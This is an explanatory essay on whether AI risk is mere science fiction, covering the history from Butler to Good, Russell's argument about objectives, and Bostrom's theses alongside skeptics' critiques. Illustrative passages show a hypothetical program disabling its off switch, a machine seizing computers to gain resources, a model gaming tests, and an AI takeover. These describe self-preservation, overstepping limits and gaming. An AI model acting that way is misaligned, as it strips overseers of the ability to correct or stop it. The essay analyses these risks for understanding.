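# Is AI risk just science fiction? The Terminator objection and replies

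## What the objection says and where it comes from

Since the early 1950s, some mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that machines more capable than people might escape human control. Columnists and other computer scientists often reply that this is science fiction, usually with *The Terminator* in mind.

Three terms come up throughout the dispute. The control problem is how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems that are more capable than people doing what people want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, put it more bluntly in a 2019 interview with Danny Fortson for *The Times* of London, asking, "How do we ensure that they never, ever have power over us?" A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. An AI system's objective is what its makers build or train it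 to achieve, which may differ from what they wanted. For instance, the software that picks posts for a social media feed may have the objective of getting people to click.

In James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, the US military entrusts its defences to a computer network called Skynet, which becomes intelligent, classes all humans as a threat and starts a nuclear war. By 2029 the survivors are close to winning, so Skynet sends a cyborg assassin, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor, the future mother of their leader. A soldier follows to protect her, and she crushes the machine in a hydraulic press.

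### Four charges

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, released an open letter on the future of the technology, and alarmed headlines followed. Michael Littman, a professor of computer science at Brown University, replied that month in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*, an op-ed for the website Live Science. He wrote that a world in which people end up "enslaved or destroyed by superintelligent machines of our own creation" is "purely science fiction."

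That phrase can carry at least four different charges, and an answer to one of them may do nothing for the others:

1. The scenario resembles a film.
2. The scenario needs a machine that becomes conscious and hates people.
3. People believe in the scenario because of fiction.
4. Nothing anyone has observed supports it.

Littman made more than one of these charges. His main target was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He made charge (1) by parodying the book's argument as a three-act screenplay that ends with the words "End scene." He made charge (2) when he dismissed "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us." He added that he would leave robot uprisings to Hollywood screenwriters.

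Littman also made a technical argument, which belongs with charge (4). The second stage of Bostrom's scenario is an "intelligence explosion", in which programs as clever as people improve themselves very quickly. Littman thought this contradicted what computer scientists know. Faster chips need factories as well as ingenuity, and the cost of those factories has also been rising exponentially. Quantum physics limits how fast a transistor can work. He also wrote that most of the problems people associate with intelligence are NP-complete, which roughly means that nobody knows a fast method that solves every case, and most experts believe none exists.

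These limits are real, but it is hard to see why they should bind at the level of human ability. Littman pointed out that people do not solve such problems exactly either. "By and large, we cheat," he wrote, by building a simplified mental model of the world and working on that. A machine could do the same, and do it better. (Littman's example of an NP-complete problem, factoring large numbers, was a poor one. Factoring is hard, as far as anyone knows, but nobody has shown it to be NP-complete, and most specialists doubt that it is.) So the argument gives some reason to doubt unlimited growth, but little reason to doubt that machines could outdo people by a wide margin, which is enough for the control problem to arise.

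The objection is still in use. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, publicly warning that the rush to build AI was "gambling with our lives". The columnist Rich Lowry responded on September 14 in The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026). He opened with Skynet, compared an intelligence explosion to the moment when Skynet becomes self-aware, which comes from the 1991 sequel, and concluded that we are not living in the plot of *The Terminator*. Four days earlier, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", while insisting that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball made a different version of charge (3), blaming the AI industry for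 imposing the story of human extinction on everyone else.

### From Butler to Good

The idea is more than a century older than the film. In June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, an Englishman then living in New Zealand who later became known as a novelist. Writing as "Cellarius", Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines. He argued that people keep improving machines and giving them more power to regulate themselves, and that this power will serve machines as intellect has served us. He expected machines to eventually succeed us as the dominant creatures on earth. People would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live more comfortably as a result.

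Butler imagined machines with "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice", and he expected them to treat people kindly because they would need people to maintain and reproduce them. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people's servitude to machines had already begun. He ended by presenting the whole subject "gratis" to the local Philosophical Society, and it is hard to judge how much of his argument he meant.

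*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research into threats to human survival, credits Butler with the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines. "Catastrophe" seems a little strong for a future in which machines keep humans as well-treated pets, though Butler thought it worth a war to prevent. He later reworked the letter into the "Book of the Machines" in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, as John Osborne notes in a short entry on the letter for the history site House Divided.

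Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up the novel's idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He told his listeners that if machines could think, people would at some stage have to "expect the machines to take control", as Butler had described in *Erewhon*. Turing added his own reasons for expecting this. Thinking machines would not die, so they could keep what they learned, and they could pool it and sharpen their wits by conversing with one another.

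Unlike Butler and Turing, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, could point to a working program. IBM's engineers had built machines that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) took this as proof that a machine can go beyond some of its designer's limitations. He complained that people who disagreed had "pooh-poohed" the danger and contradicted Butler's predictions. He thought the dominance by machines that Butler foresaw came nearer as they grew more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level.

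Wiener argued that a learning machine arrives at strategies its designer did not foresee. It also works much faster than people do, so by the time they understand what it is doing, the damage may be irreversible. If people cannot step in partway, they need to be sure from the start that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. A worse case was a machine trained on war games to direct a nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

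Wiener also drew openly on stories. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for his son's death in a factory. Wiener argued that magic in these tales grants wishes literally and that automatic machines follow instructions in the same way, so we should expect such disasters "in the real world" too.

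The last of the early figures is I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. His 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already described the intelligence explosion, in which a good enough machine designs a better one and people hand over all the problems of science to machines. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

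Good returned to the subject in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that "this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and thought it sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Yet the paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

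The suspicion in charge (3), that stories did the persuading, has some support. Turing and Wiener both named Butler, and Good said that science fiction was where people had been making his point. But the arguments do not depend on the stories. Someone who had never read *Erewhon* could follow Good's argument from its definition to its conclusion, and could reject it by finding a faulty step.

### The robot in the picture

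Most people first met the idea in a newspaper, often next to a photograph of a metal skeleton with red eyes, rather than through Wiener or Good. Russell told Fortson that he refuses an interview "until you agree not to put a Terminator on it", because the media are fond of putting one on anything to do with AI. Fortson admitted that his own newspaper had recently run a Terminator with a review of Russell's book. He also found it ironic that two years earlier Russell had been behind *Slaughterbots*, a short dystopian film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down student protesters. Russell is therefore not against using fiction to make a point.

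Journalists and skeptics both use the Terminator when they discuss AI risk. When the website Truthdig shared a report by the *Guardian*'s science editor, it used a still from *Terminator 3*, and the text of *Will the Machines Ever Rise Up?* opened with the question of whether machines would one day "willfully turn on their human creators". Scientific American's essay *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues against worrying about AI risk.

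Riley Curtin's *Apocalypse Delayed* (2026), a chapter on the second *Terminator* film and its place in public debate, argues that the film makes it much harder for experts to give a more grounded account of AI. This is plausible, but Curtin doesn't measure the effect. Neil Steinberg's *Chicago Sun-Times* column *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?* is one example. Steinberg put the question in his title to Google's chatbot Gemini, which replied that the scenarios people worry about generally don't look like *The Terminator*. Steinberg protested that this was "the precise scenario that first came to my mind", though in his version a jealous doorbell calls in the nuclear strike.

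A reader who sees the control problem discussed under such a picture will naturally assume it concerns that kind of robot. The hatred in charge (2) comes from this assumption. Russell and others reject the idea that hatred is the danger and say the danger lies in a badly chosen objective.

### Charge (1): it resembles a film

Charge (1) can be answered without discussing AI, because a claim's appearance in a film doesn't make it true or false. Novelists wrote about people travelling to the moon a century before NASA sent anyone there. They have also written about time travel, which no one has achieved.

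*The Terminator* contains some technology that now exists and some that doesn't. Its assassin travels in time, which is still impossible as far as anyone knows. It also finds Sarah Connor by imitating her mother's voice on the telephone, and software that copies a particular person's voice is now common. Flying machines hunt people in the film's future, and according to Russell, the Swiss defence department built a small hunting drone after seeing *Slaughterbots* to find out whether it could. Each technology has to be checked separately, and its appearance in the film isn't evidence either way.

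Russell's preferred comparison is nuclear energy. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting it as "moonshine". The next day, as Russell tells it, another physicist, Leo Szilard, worked out how to do it, and twelve years later atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. H. G. Wells had written about atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The example is a strong argument against dismissing an idea because it appeared in a novel, but weak evidence for anything more, since people remember the stories that came true and nobody counts the rest. Lowry grants that science fiction is "sometimes prescient".

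Part of the objection holds up when it is stated more carefully. Storytellers choose catastrophes that an audience will enjoy, and people come to find the dramatic version of the future likely and the dull version far-fetched. Beard and Torres cite Bostrom's name for this error, "good-story bias". A film needs a villain and heroes with some chance of winning, so the details of *The Terminator* deserve little weight as predictions. Yisong Yue, a professor of computing at Caltech whom Curtin quotes, called many of the ways in which films have AI kill people "completely ludicrous". But he left open the possibility of serious harm, saying that to the extent AI could do a lot of harm, the manner of it "will not be anything like what's in these movies".

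Lowry's first argument shows how little the resemblance to the film proves on its own. He reasons that people have seen how the film ends and are therefore unlikely to give an AI custody of nuclear weapons. That may be right, and it would prevent the film's scenario, but it does not address dangers that don't require an AI to control nuclear weapons. When Lowry goes on to consider killer robots and engineered viruses, he has to move from charge (1) to charge (4), arguing that he cannot see how a hostile AI would carry out the killing.

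## The reply that the danger is a wrong objective, not malice

The second charge is that the scenario needs a machine that becomes conscious and hates people. Those who worry about the control problem usually reply that a capable machine with the wrong objective would be enough, even without consciousness or hatred.

### What the FAQs answer

Many people first meet this reply in a list of frequently asked questions, and one of the best known is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). Its question 1.1 begins "Sounds a lot like science fiction" and asks whether anyone thinks about this in the real world. Alexander answers yes and names Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, among others. He adds that the AI company DeepMind made Google promise an ethics board as a condition of buying it. This shows that serious people are worried, but not that they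 are right, so it won't persuade a skeptic who thinks science fiction has misled them.

Alexander answers charge (2) later, when he asks why a superintelligence would ever be hostile. Suppose people tell one to cure cancer, and it weighs only how much cancer is left, how fast the method works and how likely it is to succeed. Launching every nuclear missile scores best on all three, because killing everyone would eliminate cancer quickly and reliably. Alexander says the superintelligence would know that nobody wanted this, but its makers built it to carry out the command, not to please them. He compares it to people who use contraception, who know that evolution gave them sexual desire so that they would reproduce but don't care about that purpose.

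The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has worked on the control problem for many years, takes a similar line in its undated *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. MIRI grants that a badly programmed machine could be malevolent. It thinks another failure more likely, in which designers choose motivations that look safe, and a powerful machine finds that it can best satisfy them with the resources that keep people alive. It quotes its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but can use your atoms for something else. As for consciousness, MIRI replies that an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that solves problems better than people do, whether or not it has a mind. (The Reddit forum r/ControlProblem has an FAQ in its wiki too, though its text was not available.)

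Both FAQs are dated in one respect. Alexander wrote that computers do exactly what you tell them, without trying to interpret what you meant. That is true of programs people write by hand, but recent chatbots usually work out what the user meant.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, now gives a version that allows for this. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his example of an AI told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI would conclude that it should get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. Hinton thinks the smart one is still dangerous even though it understands the request, because it may work out subgoals of its own, and taking control is often "the way to get stuff done."

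### A fixed objective

Russell put the argument about objectives in mathematical terms in a 2014 comment for the website Edge. Suppose the state of the world depends on *n* quantities and the objective depends on only *k* of them. A system that maximises the objective will often push the remaining quantities to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to King Midas's wish and, like Wiener, to the sorcerer's apprentice.

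In an invented example, a program runs a warehouse and has 100 units of effort to divide between speed and safety. Each unit it spends on speed ships one parcel. If it spends *s* units on safety, up to 40, the warehouse has 20 − 0.5*s* accidents. The owners score the program only on parcels shipped, but they actually value parcels shipped minus 5 for every accident.

| Units on safety | Parcels (the program's score) | Accidents | Worth to the owners |
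|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The program sets *s* = 0. It ships 100 parcels and causes 20 accidents, and its owners are no better off than if they had shipped nothing. The worth to the owners is 1.5*s*, so each unit the program moves from safety to speed raises its score by 1 and lowers that worth by 1.5. If it starts at 40 units of safety, a less skilled program that gets only halfway to the best score leaves the owners with 30, while one that reaches the best score leaves them with nothing. The more skilled program produces the worse outcome, even though it has no feelings about the people it injures.

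In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell describes a "standard model" for building AI, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. He expects that machines might take control while pursuing objectives "that we ourselves have inserted", without needing a consciousness that invents its own. He writes that a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences perfectly are enough "to assure catastrophe".

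"Assure" seems too strong. The warehouse program harms people only because speed and safety compete for the same effort. If safety took no effort, the program would have no reason to cut it. The harm is also limited, because the program can only divide up its 100 units. For a catastrophe, the objective has to leave out something vital, and the machine needs both a reason to use that thing up and the power to do so. Russell is writing about general-purpose AI in the real world, where many things compete for land, energy and attention, so these conditions are not far-fetched. But a slightly wrong objective doesn't automatically meet them.

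The example also assumes that someone wrote the objective down, which nobody does for a modern chatbot. Its makers train it partly on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). At a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton warned that a system may give answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. High ratings are easier to measure than real help, just as parcels are easier to count than everything the warehouse's owners care about. Experiments can test whether training on ratings leads real models to pursue unintended goals.

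### Many goals, similar means

Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that even a very intelligent machine need not outgrow a stupid goal. He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. His orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A superintelligence might have no final goal except to calculate the digits of pi, or to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island.

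Bostrom defines "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Some philosophers believe in moral truths that any fully rational being would recognise and act on. Bostrom doesn't deny this, but replies that a machine could be highly intelligent on his definition and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those truths. He borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but a man who had it could plainly still be very good at planning, which is all Bostrom's argument requires.

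This is a claim about what is possible, and even so Bostrom allows exceptions. A mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Bostrom defended the idea again in *Superintelligence*. According to a 2014 commentary, *bostrom on superintelligence 1*, he answers some critics there by appealing to the possibility of final goals that are stable and overwhelmingly strong. The commentary stresses that he claims only that a machine *could* have such goals. How likely engineers are to build one is a separate question. (Bostrom did think it would probably be easier to give a machine the goal of calculating pi than a human set of values.)

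Orthogonality also gives us reason to doubt that a machine would hate us. Bostrom repeats Yudkowsky's example of old pulp magazine covers, which showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if aliens would share the artist's tastes. Resentment of one's makers is also a human motive, and we have no more reason to expect it in a machine than to expect kindness.

So why expect any danger from a machine that only wants to calculate pi? Bostrom's answer is instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final ones, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

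- staying in existence;
- keeping its present final goals;
- becoming more intelligent;
- improving its technology;
- acquiring resources.

Alexander's FAQ gives a numerical example of the last of these. A machine has a year to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, and its own computer can calculate a trillion in that time. If it instead spent a month getting control of a supercomputer two hundred times faster, it would still finish the year with more than 180 trillion digits. The attempt is therefore worth making unless it is very likely to fail or to get the machine shut down. Taking control of every computer in the world would let it calculate even more digits.

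The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008 and called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, whatever else they want, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. A machine could likewise have reason to preserve itself without feeling an urge to. Bostrom concludes that a machine calculating pi would in many situations have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. He adds in a footnote that people might be threats and that they "certainly constitute physical resources."

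The thesis has more exceptions than short versions of it suggest. Bostrom notes that an agent that can't easily get resources may not find them worth the effort, and that an agent with equally powerful rivals has to take them into account. Extra intelligence is not always useful either. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. The thesis still gives strong reason to worry about a machine that plans far ahead, has a goal it can never finish and faces little opposition, but much less reason to worry about a weaker machine with a modest task.

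### The off switch

The warehouse example shows how a program can have a reason to survive without any wish to live, hatred or fear. Suppose there is now a 50% chance that the owners will switch the program off before it ships anything. If it puts all its effort into speed, it will ship 50 parcels on average. If it instead spends one unit of effort on making sure that nobody can switch it off, it will ship 99 for certain, so it disables the switch. Doing so would increase the expected number of parcels whenever the chance of a shutdown was above 1%.

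Correcting the objective doesn't remove this incentive. If the program has its owners' real values, it spends 40 units on safety, and the expected worth is 30 if it leaves the off switch alone and 59 if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch might do no harm if the objective is right. But the owners keep the switch in case they have made a mistake, and a program that is certain of its objective doesn't account for that possibility.

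The calculation assumes that the program can represent its own shutdown, prevent it, and plan far enough ahead to account for the benefit of doing so. Ordinary warehouse software can't do any of these things.

Russell's remedy is to take away the certainty. In *If We Succeed* he proposes machines that try to satisfy people's preferences without knowing exactly what those are, and that treat what people say and do as evidence about them. Suppose such a machine is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +60 or −100 to its owner. It has three options:

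- If it acts at once, the expected worth is half of 60 minus half of 100, which is −20.
- If it drops the idea, the worth is 0.
- If it proposes the action to an owner who knows the true value and can veto it, the owner allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The expected worth is half of 60 plus half of 0, which is 30.

So the machine asks, and it has a reason to leave the veto working. In general, if the action's unknown worth is *U*, asking gives the average of whichever is larger, *U* or 0, which is never less than the machine would get on average by deciding for itself. This idea underlies a result Russell reports, that a machine unsure of people's preferences never loses, in expectation, by letting them switch it off.

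Alexander's *Book Review* (2020) of Russell's *Human Compatible* describes a machine that starts turning his dog into paperclips. When he shouts and lunges for the switch, the machine takes this as evidence that it has misunderstood what he wants and lets him turn it off.

The calculation assumes that the machine aims at what its owner wants, that asking has little downside, and that the owner knows the answer and acts on it. Suppose instead that the owner sometimes makes the wrong decision, and that the machine is 90% sure the action is good. Acting at once is now worth 44 on average, while asking a perfect owner is worth 54. But if the owner is wrong more than about 16% of the time, asking is worth less than 44, and the machine does better to act without permission. The machine also expects less benefit from asking as it learns, and once it is certain, it expects none from the owner's veto,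 even if it is wrong.

Russell acknowledges several of these difficulties. People do not always act on their preferences, so a machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that they wanted to lose. Preferences also change over time, and a machine might change them to make them easier to satisfy. Alexander adds that the machine's starting guesses can be a problem. In an example he takes from Russell's book, a robot concludes that someone values a paperclip at 80 cents, when that is true only at weekends and the value on weekdays is 12 cents. The robot will never discover this if it didn't consider the possibility to begin with, but if it considers every possibility, it can never generalise from what it sees. Russell's proposal is a promising design for a machine that wouldn't resist correction, but a lot has to go right for it to work.

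### Does Skynet hate anyone?

People who make the argument about objectives often add that it is nothing like *The Terminator*. In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on the podcast *The Weeds* that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk with stories in which "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns. She called that ridiculous. In a 2018 interview, Sam Harris dismissed the "Terminator scenario" of spontaneously malicious robots as a cartoon fear. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that "everything here is supposed to be cause and effect" and that nobody sensible on his side thought computer chips would break the laws of physics to be nasty.

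*AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022), a post by skluug on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes both of them and objects that they have the film wrong. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat" and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In the second, Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and "try to pull the plug", and it fights back. Neither account mentions hatred. skluug argues that both describe instrumental convergence, and suggests that critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague.

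Matthew Yglesias, who had asked Piper the question on the podcast, took the same side in *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022). He reads the first film as a story about a bad instruction, in which people tell Skynet to eliminate threats and it decides that everyone is a threat. In the second, he writes, Skynet "can't achieve its goals if it's dead". He thinks Skynet is a decent introduction to the problem, but separates it from the androids with shotguns, which take up most of the screen time.

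Skluug and Yglesias are right on the narrow question of hatred, since the dialogue gives Skynet's motive as self-defence. But they read too much into the lines they quote, which don't show what Skynet's final goal was, or whether it had one beyond its own survival. A machine that valued survival for its own sake would fight back just as hard as one that needed to stay switched on to finish a task, but only the second machine would illustrate Bostrom's argument. Skynet also becomes self-aware in the second film just before the trouble starts, so the film does include the consciousness described in charge (2).

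Piper and Yudkowsky still have good reason to distance themselves from the film, since most people remember it for its time travel and gunfights. skluug concedes that the film barely portrays superintelligence, since its war is a roughly fair fight, and says that the real danger might therefore be worse. But he thinks many people reject the comparison mainly because they don't want to sound silly, and he calls that dishonest. He has a point, because "the danger doesn't require hatred" is a good answer to charge (2) without the further claim that the danger is nothing like Skynet, which is partly false.

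### Who calls the shots

Paul Christiano's warning about an AI takeover doesn't mention malice either. Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, opened the Toronto lectures on November 9, 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are pursuing goals and "call the shots", as humans do on Earth today. If Christiano, someone in the audience or Donald Trump wanted to stop them, they would have as little success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

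Christiano's definition of a takeover depends only on whether people could still stop the systems, so Butler's comfortable future counts as one too. The definition doesn't specify what goals the systems would have or how they would feel about us. It also doesn't require anyone to die, although Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover or soon afterwards.

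## The skeptics' answer that the argument is still science fiction

Many skeptics accept that the argument about objectives doesn't depend on machines hating people, but still call it science fiction. They say it still has an all-powerful machine that ends the world, which was always the far-fetched part. They argue that the idea comes from stories, that it contradicts itself, that nobody has explained how everyone would die, and that it suits the companies building AI.

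### The idea comes from stories

In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, argues in detail for charge (3), that people believe in the scenario because of fiction. He writes that novelists such as Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov have given ideas to several generations of engineers, and that some college courses use science fiction to teach computer science. He worries that popular stories make certain concepts seem established whether or not they are valid. The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that technologists who speak earnestly of thinking machines "leverage their audiences' familiarity" with such fiction. Ball accuses the AI industry of spending years grooming the public to be shocked by its warnings.

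The history is broadly right, but where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the ring structure of benzene from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because it fits their experiments.

The origin of a belief does matter when little else supports it. Good's and Bostrom's arguments can be judged by checking their steps, but the probabilities that people attach to the conclusion are much harder to check. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm in September when millions of people learned that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave a figure above 10% for the next decade. Such figures are largely personal judgments. A lifetime of films could have raised or lowered them, and the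 person giving the figure would find it hard to tell.

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) make a more careful version of the charge by distinguishing worry that responds to new evidence from worry that doesn't. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus infects humanity, is no reason to fear the fungus, but a scientific paper showing that it can infect mice would be. They call Skynet "charismatic", meaning that it gets more attention than the evidence for it warrants. They think the arrival of ChatGPT was a good reason to worry a bit more about superintelligence, and that films account for some of the remaining worry.

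The skeptics concede that they haven't estimated how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without that estimate, they can't know that people worry too much, because films may have increased a worry that was too small to begin with. They acknowledge a similar case in climate change, where *The Day After Tomorrow* showed an impossibly sudden ice age but still drew attention to a real danger.

Bostrom's good-story bias can also lead people both to overestimate dramatic risks and to underestimate dull ones. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nothing to replace it. Few people make such films because they wouldn't be much fun to watch, so the scenario seems far-fetched even if it is more likely than a war against robots. Bostrom concluded that we should shift probability from the dramatic risks to the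 dull ones, and possibly raise our estimate of the total risk.

Suppose, to make up some figures, that someone puts the chance of a robot war at 4% and the chance that AI kills everyone suddenly at 0.1%. If films have doubled her estimate for the war and cut her estimate for sudden extinction to a tenth of what it should be, the corrected figures are 2% and 1%, and the total falls from 4.1% to 3%. But if films have cut the estimate for sudden extinction to a fiftieth, its corrected figure is 5% and the total rises to 7%. Knowing that the bias exists therefore doesn't tell us whether we are too worried about AI overall. (It is also hard to avoid. Bostrom tentatively ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out, and put first the malicious release of tiny self-replicating robots that eat the biosphere, which would make a good film.)

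Yudkowsky made a related point in a 2007 essay about generalising from fictional evidence, by which he meant treating events in a story as if they had happened. A screenwriter decides what Skynet does, so its rebellion is not a data point about how machines behave. The same goes for the human victory. A person who feels sure that someone would pull the plug in time, because in films someone usually does, is relying on fictional evidence too. (Whether AI models themselves learn bad behaviour from such stories is a separate question.)

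Grba also criticises the argument itself. He sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would think of domination and adopt it as its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom claims only that control would be useful for other purposes. Grba is more persuasive when he complains that Russell treats human interests as if they never conflicted. If people want incompatible things, it is unclear whose wishes a machine should follow, but that makes the control problem harder rather than fictional.

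### Too clever to be so stupid

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has objected that the story contradicts itself, because the imagined AI is clever enough to destroy the world but too stupid to understand what people meant by their instructions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has expressed a milder doubt. In a 2024 newspaper interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she said she didn't believe that a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values", such as the belief that killing all humans is wrong.

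The usual reply to Andreessen, which Alexander illustrates with contraception, is that understanding an intention differs from being moved by it. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a machine could understand us perfectly and still do something else. Even Bostrom's crude early example doesn't depend on a misunderstanding. A superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom blames its makers, who mistakenly gave it a final goal that should have been only a means.

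So there is no contradiction, but the reply fits today's language models less well than it fits an imaginary machine. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get rid of a headache gets ordinary remedies, not a method that would end the headache by killing them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, which gives it a good grasp of what people usually mean. Later training rewards answers that people approve of, which mostly act on the intended meaning. A model could in principle understand an intention without acting on it, but so far training has usually produced both. That is some evidence for Mitchell's view, and it makes the genie who grants wishes literally a poor guide to how these systems are likely to fail.

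It doesn't settle the matter, because a system can learn to win approval without pursuing what people want, as Hinton warned. Suppose a programmer asks for working code and judges the result by whether it passes her tests. A model could know she wants working code and still have learned, from thousands of similar tasks, to aim at passing the tests. Understanding her better would also help it predict which faults she will miss. Mitchell and Hinton therefore disagree about what training will produce in systems much more capable than today's, and experiments on current models can only partly resolve that disagreement.

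### From motive to extinction

Marcus thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but he doesn't believe machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. Even if they were, and nobody could unplug them, he says someone would still have to explain how a motive and superintelligence would lead to the death of every human being. He has never seen anyone do this with any sophistication. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He praises it as "entertaining science fiction" and as a call to take the risk seriously, but finds its account of the extinction itself weak. He also thinks people who make such predictions underrate humanity and know very little about how wars work.

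More sober accounts have the same gap. Swoboda and colleagues, who use "existential risk" to mean extinction, reconstruct the standard argument, in which a badly specified objective leads to a superintelligence that resists correction. Their version ends with people losing control, but none of its steps explains why that would lead to extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. An amateur who plays the best chess program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves it will make. If he could predict all its moves, he could play as well as it does. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a flaw in one scenario shows there is no danger, since a superintelligence could choose a different plan.

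But the confidence in chess comes from experience. Programs have beaten people in a great many games, whereas nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity. Chess players also start with equal forces. A grandmaster who gave a beginner enough extra pieces would lose, and people would start with the armies, the power stations and the off switches. Perhaps a large enough advantage in intelligence would overcome all that, but Marcus wants someone to show, among other things, how large it would have to be.

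Chess also has a fixed definition of winning. A machine with a task to finish would have "won" once people could no longer stop it, and it might have no further reason to kill them. The chess comparison therefore supports a takeover in Christiano's sense much better than it supports extinction. An argument for extinction needs a further premise, for example that the machine would keep taking land and energy until people couldn't live on what remained. That could happen if the machine's objective is never finished, but the premise needs its own defence.

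Disagreements about such steps seem to be common. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* into premises. On existential risk, they found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and causal claims, and seldom over present facts. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, expected everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tried to manipulate them, and expected breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting lead. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and that there would be no second chance after extinction.

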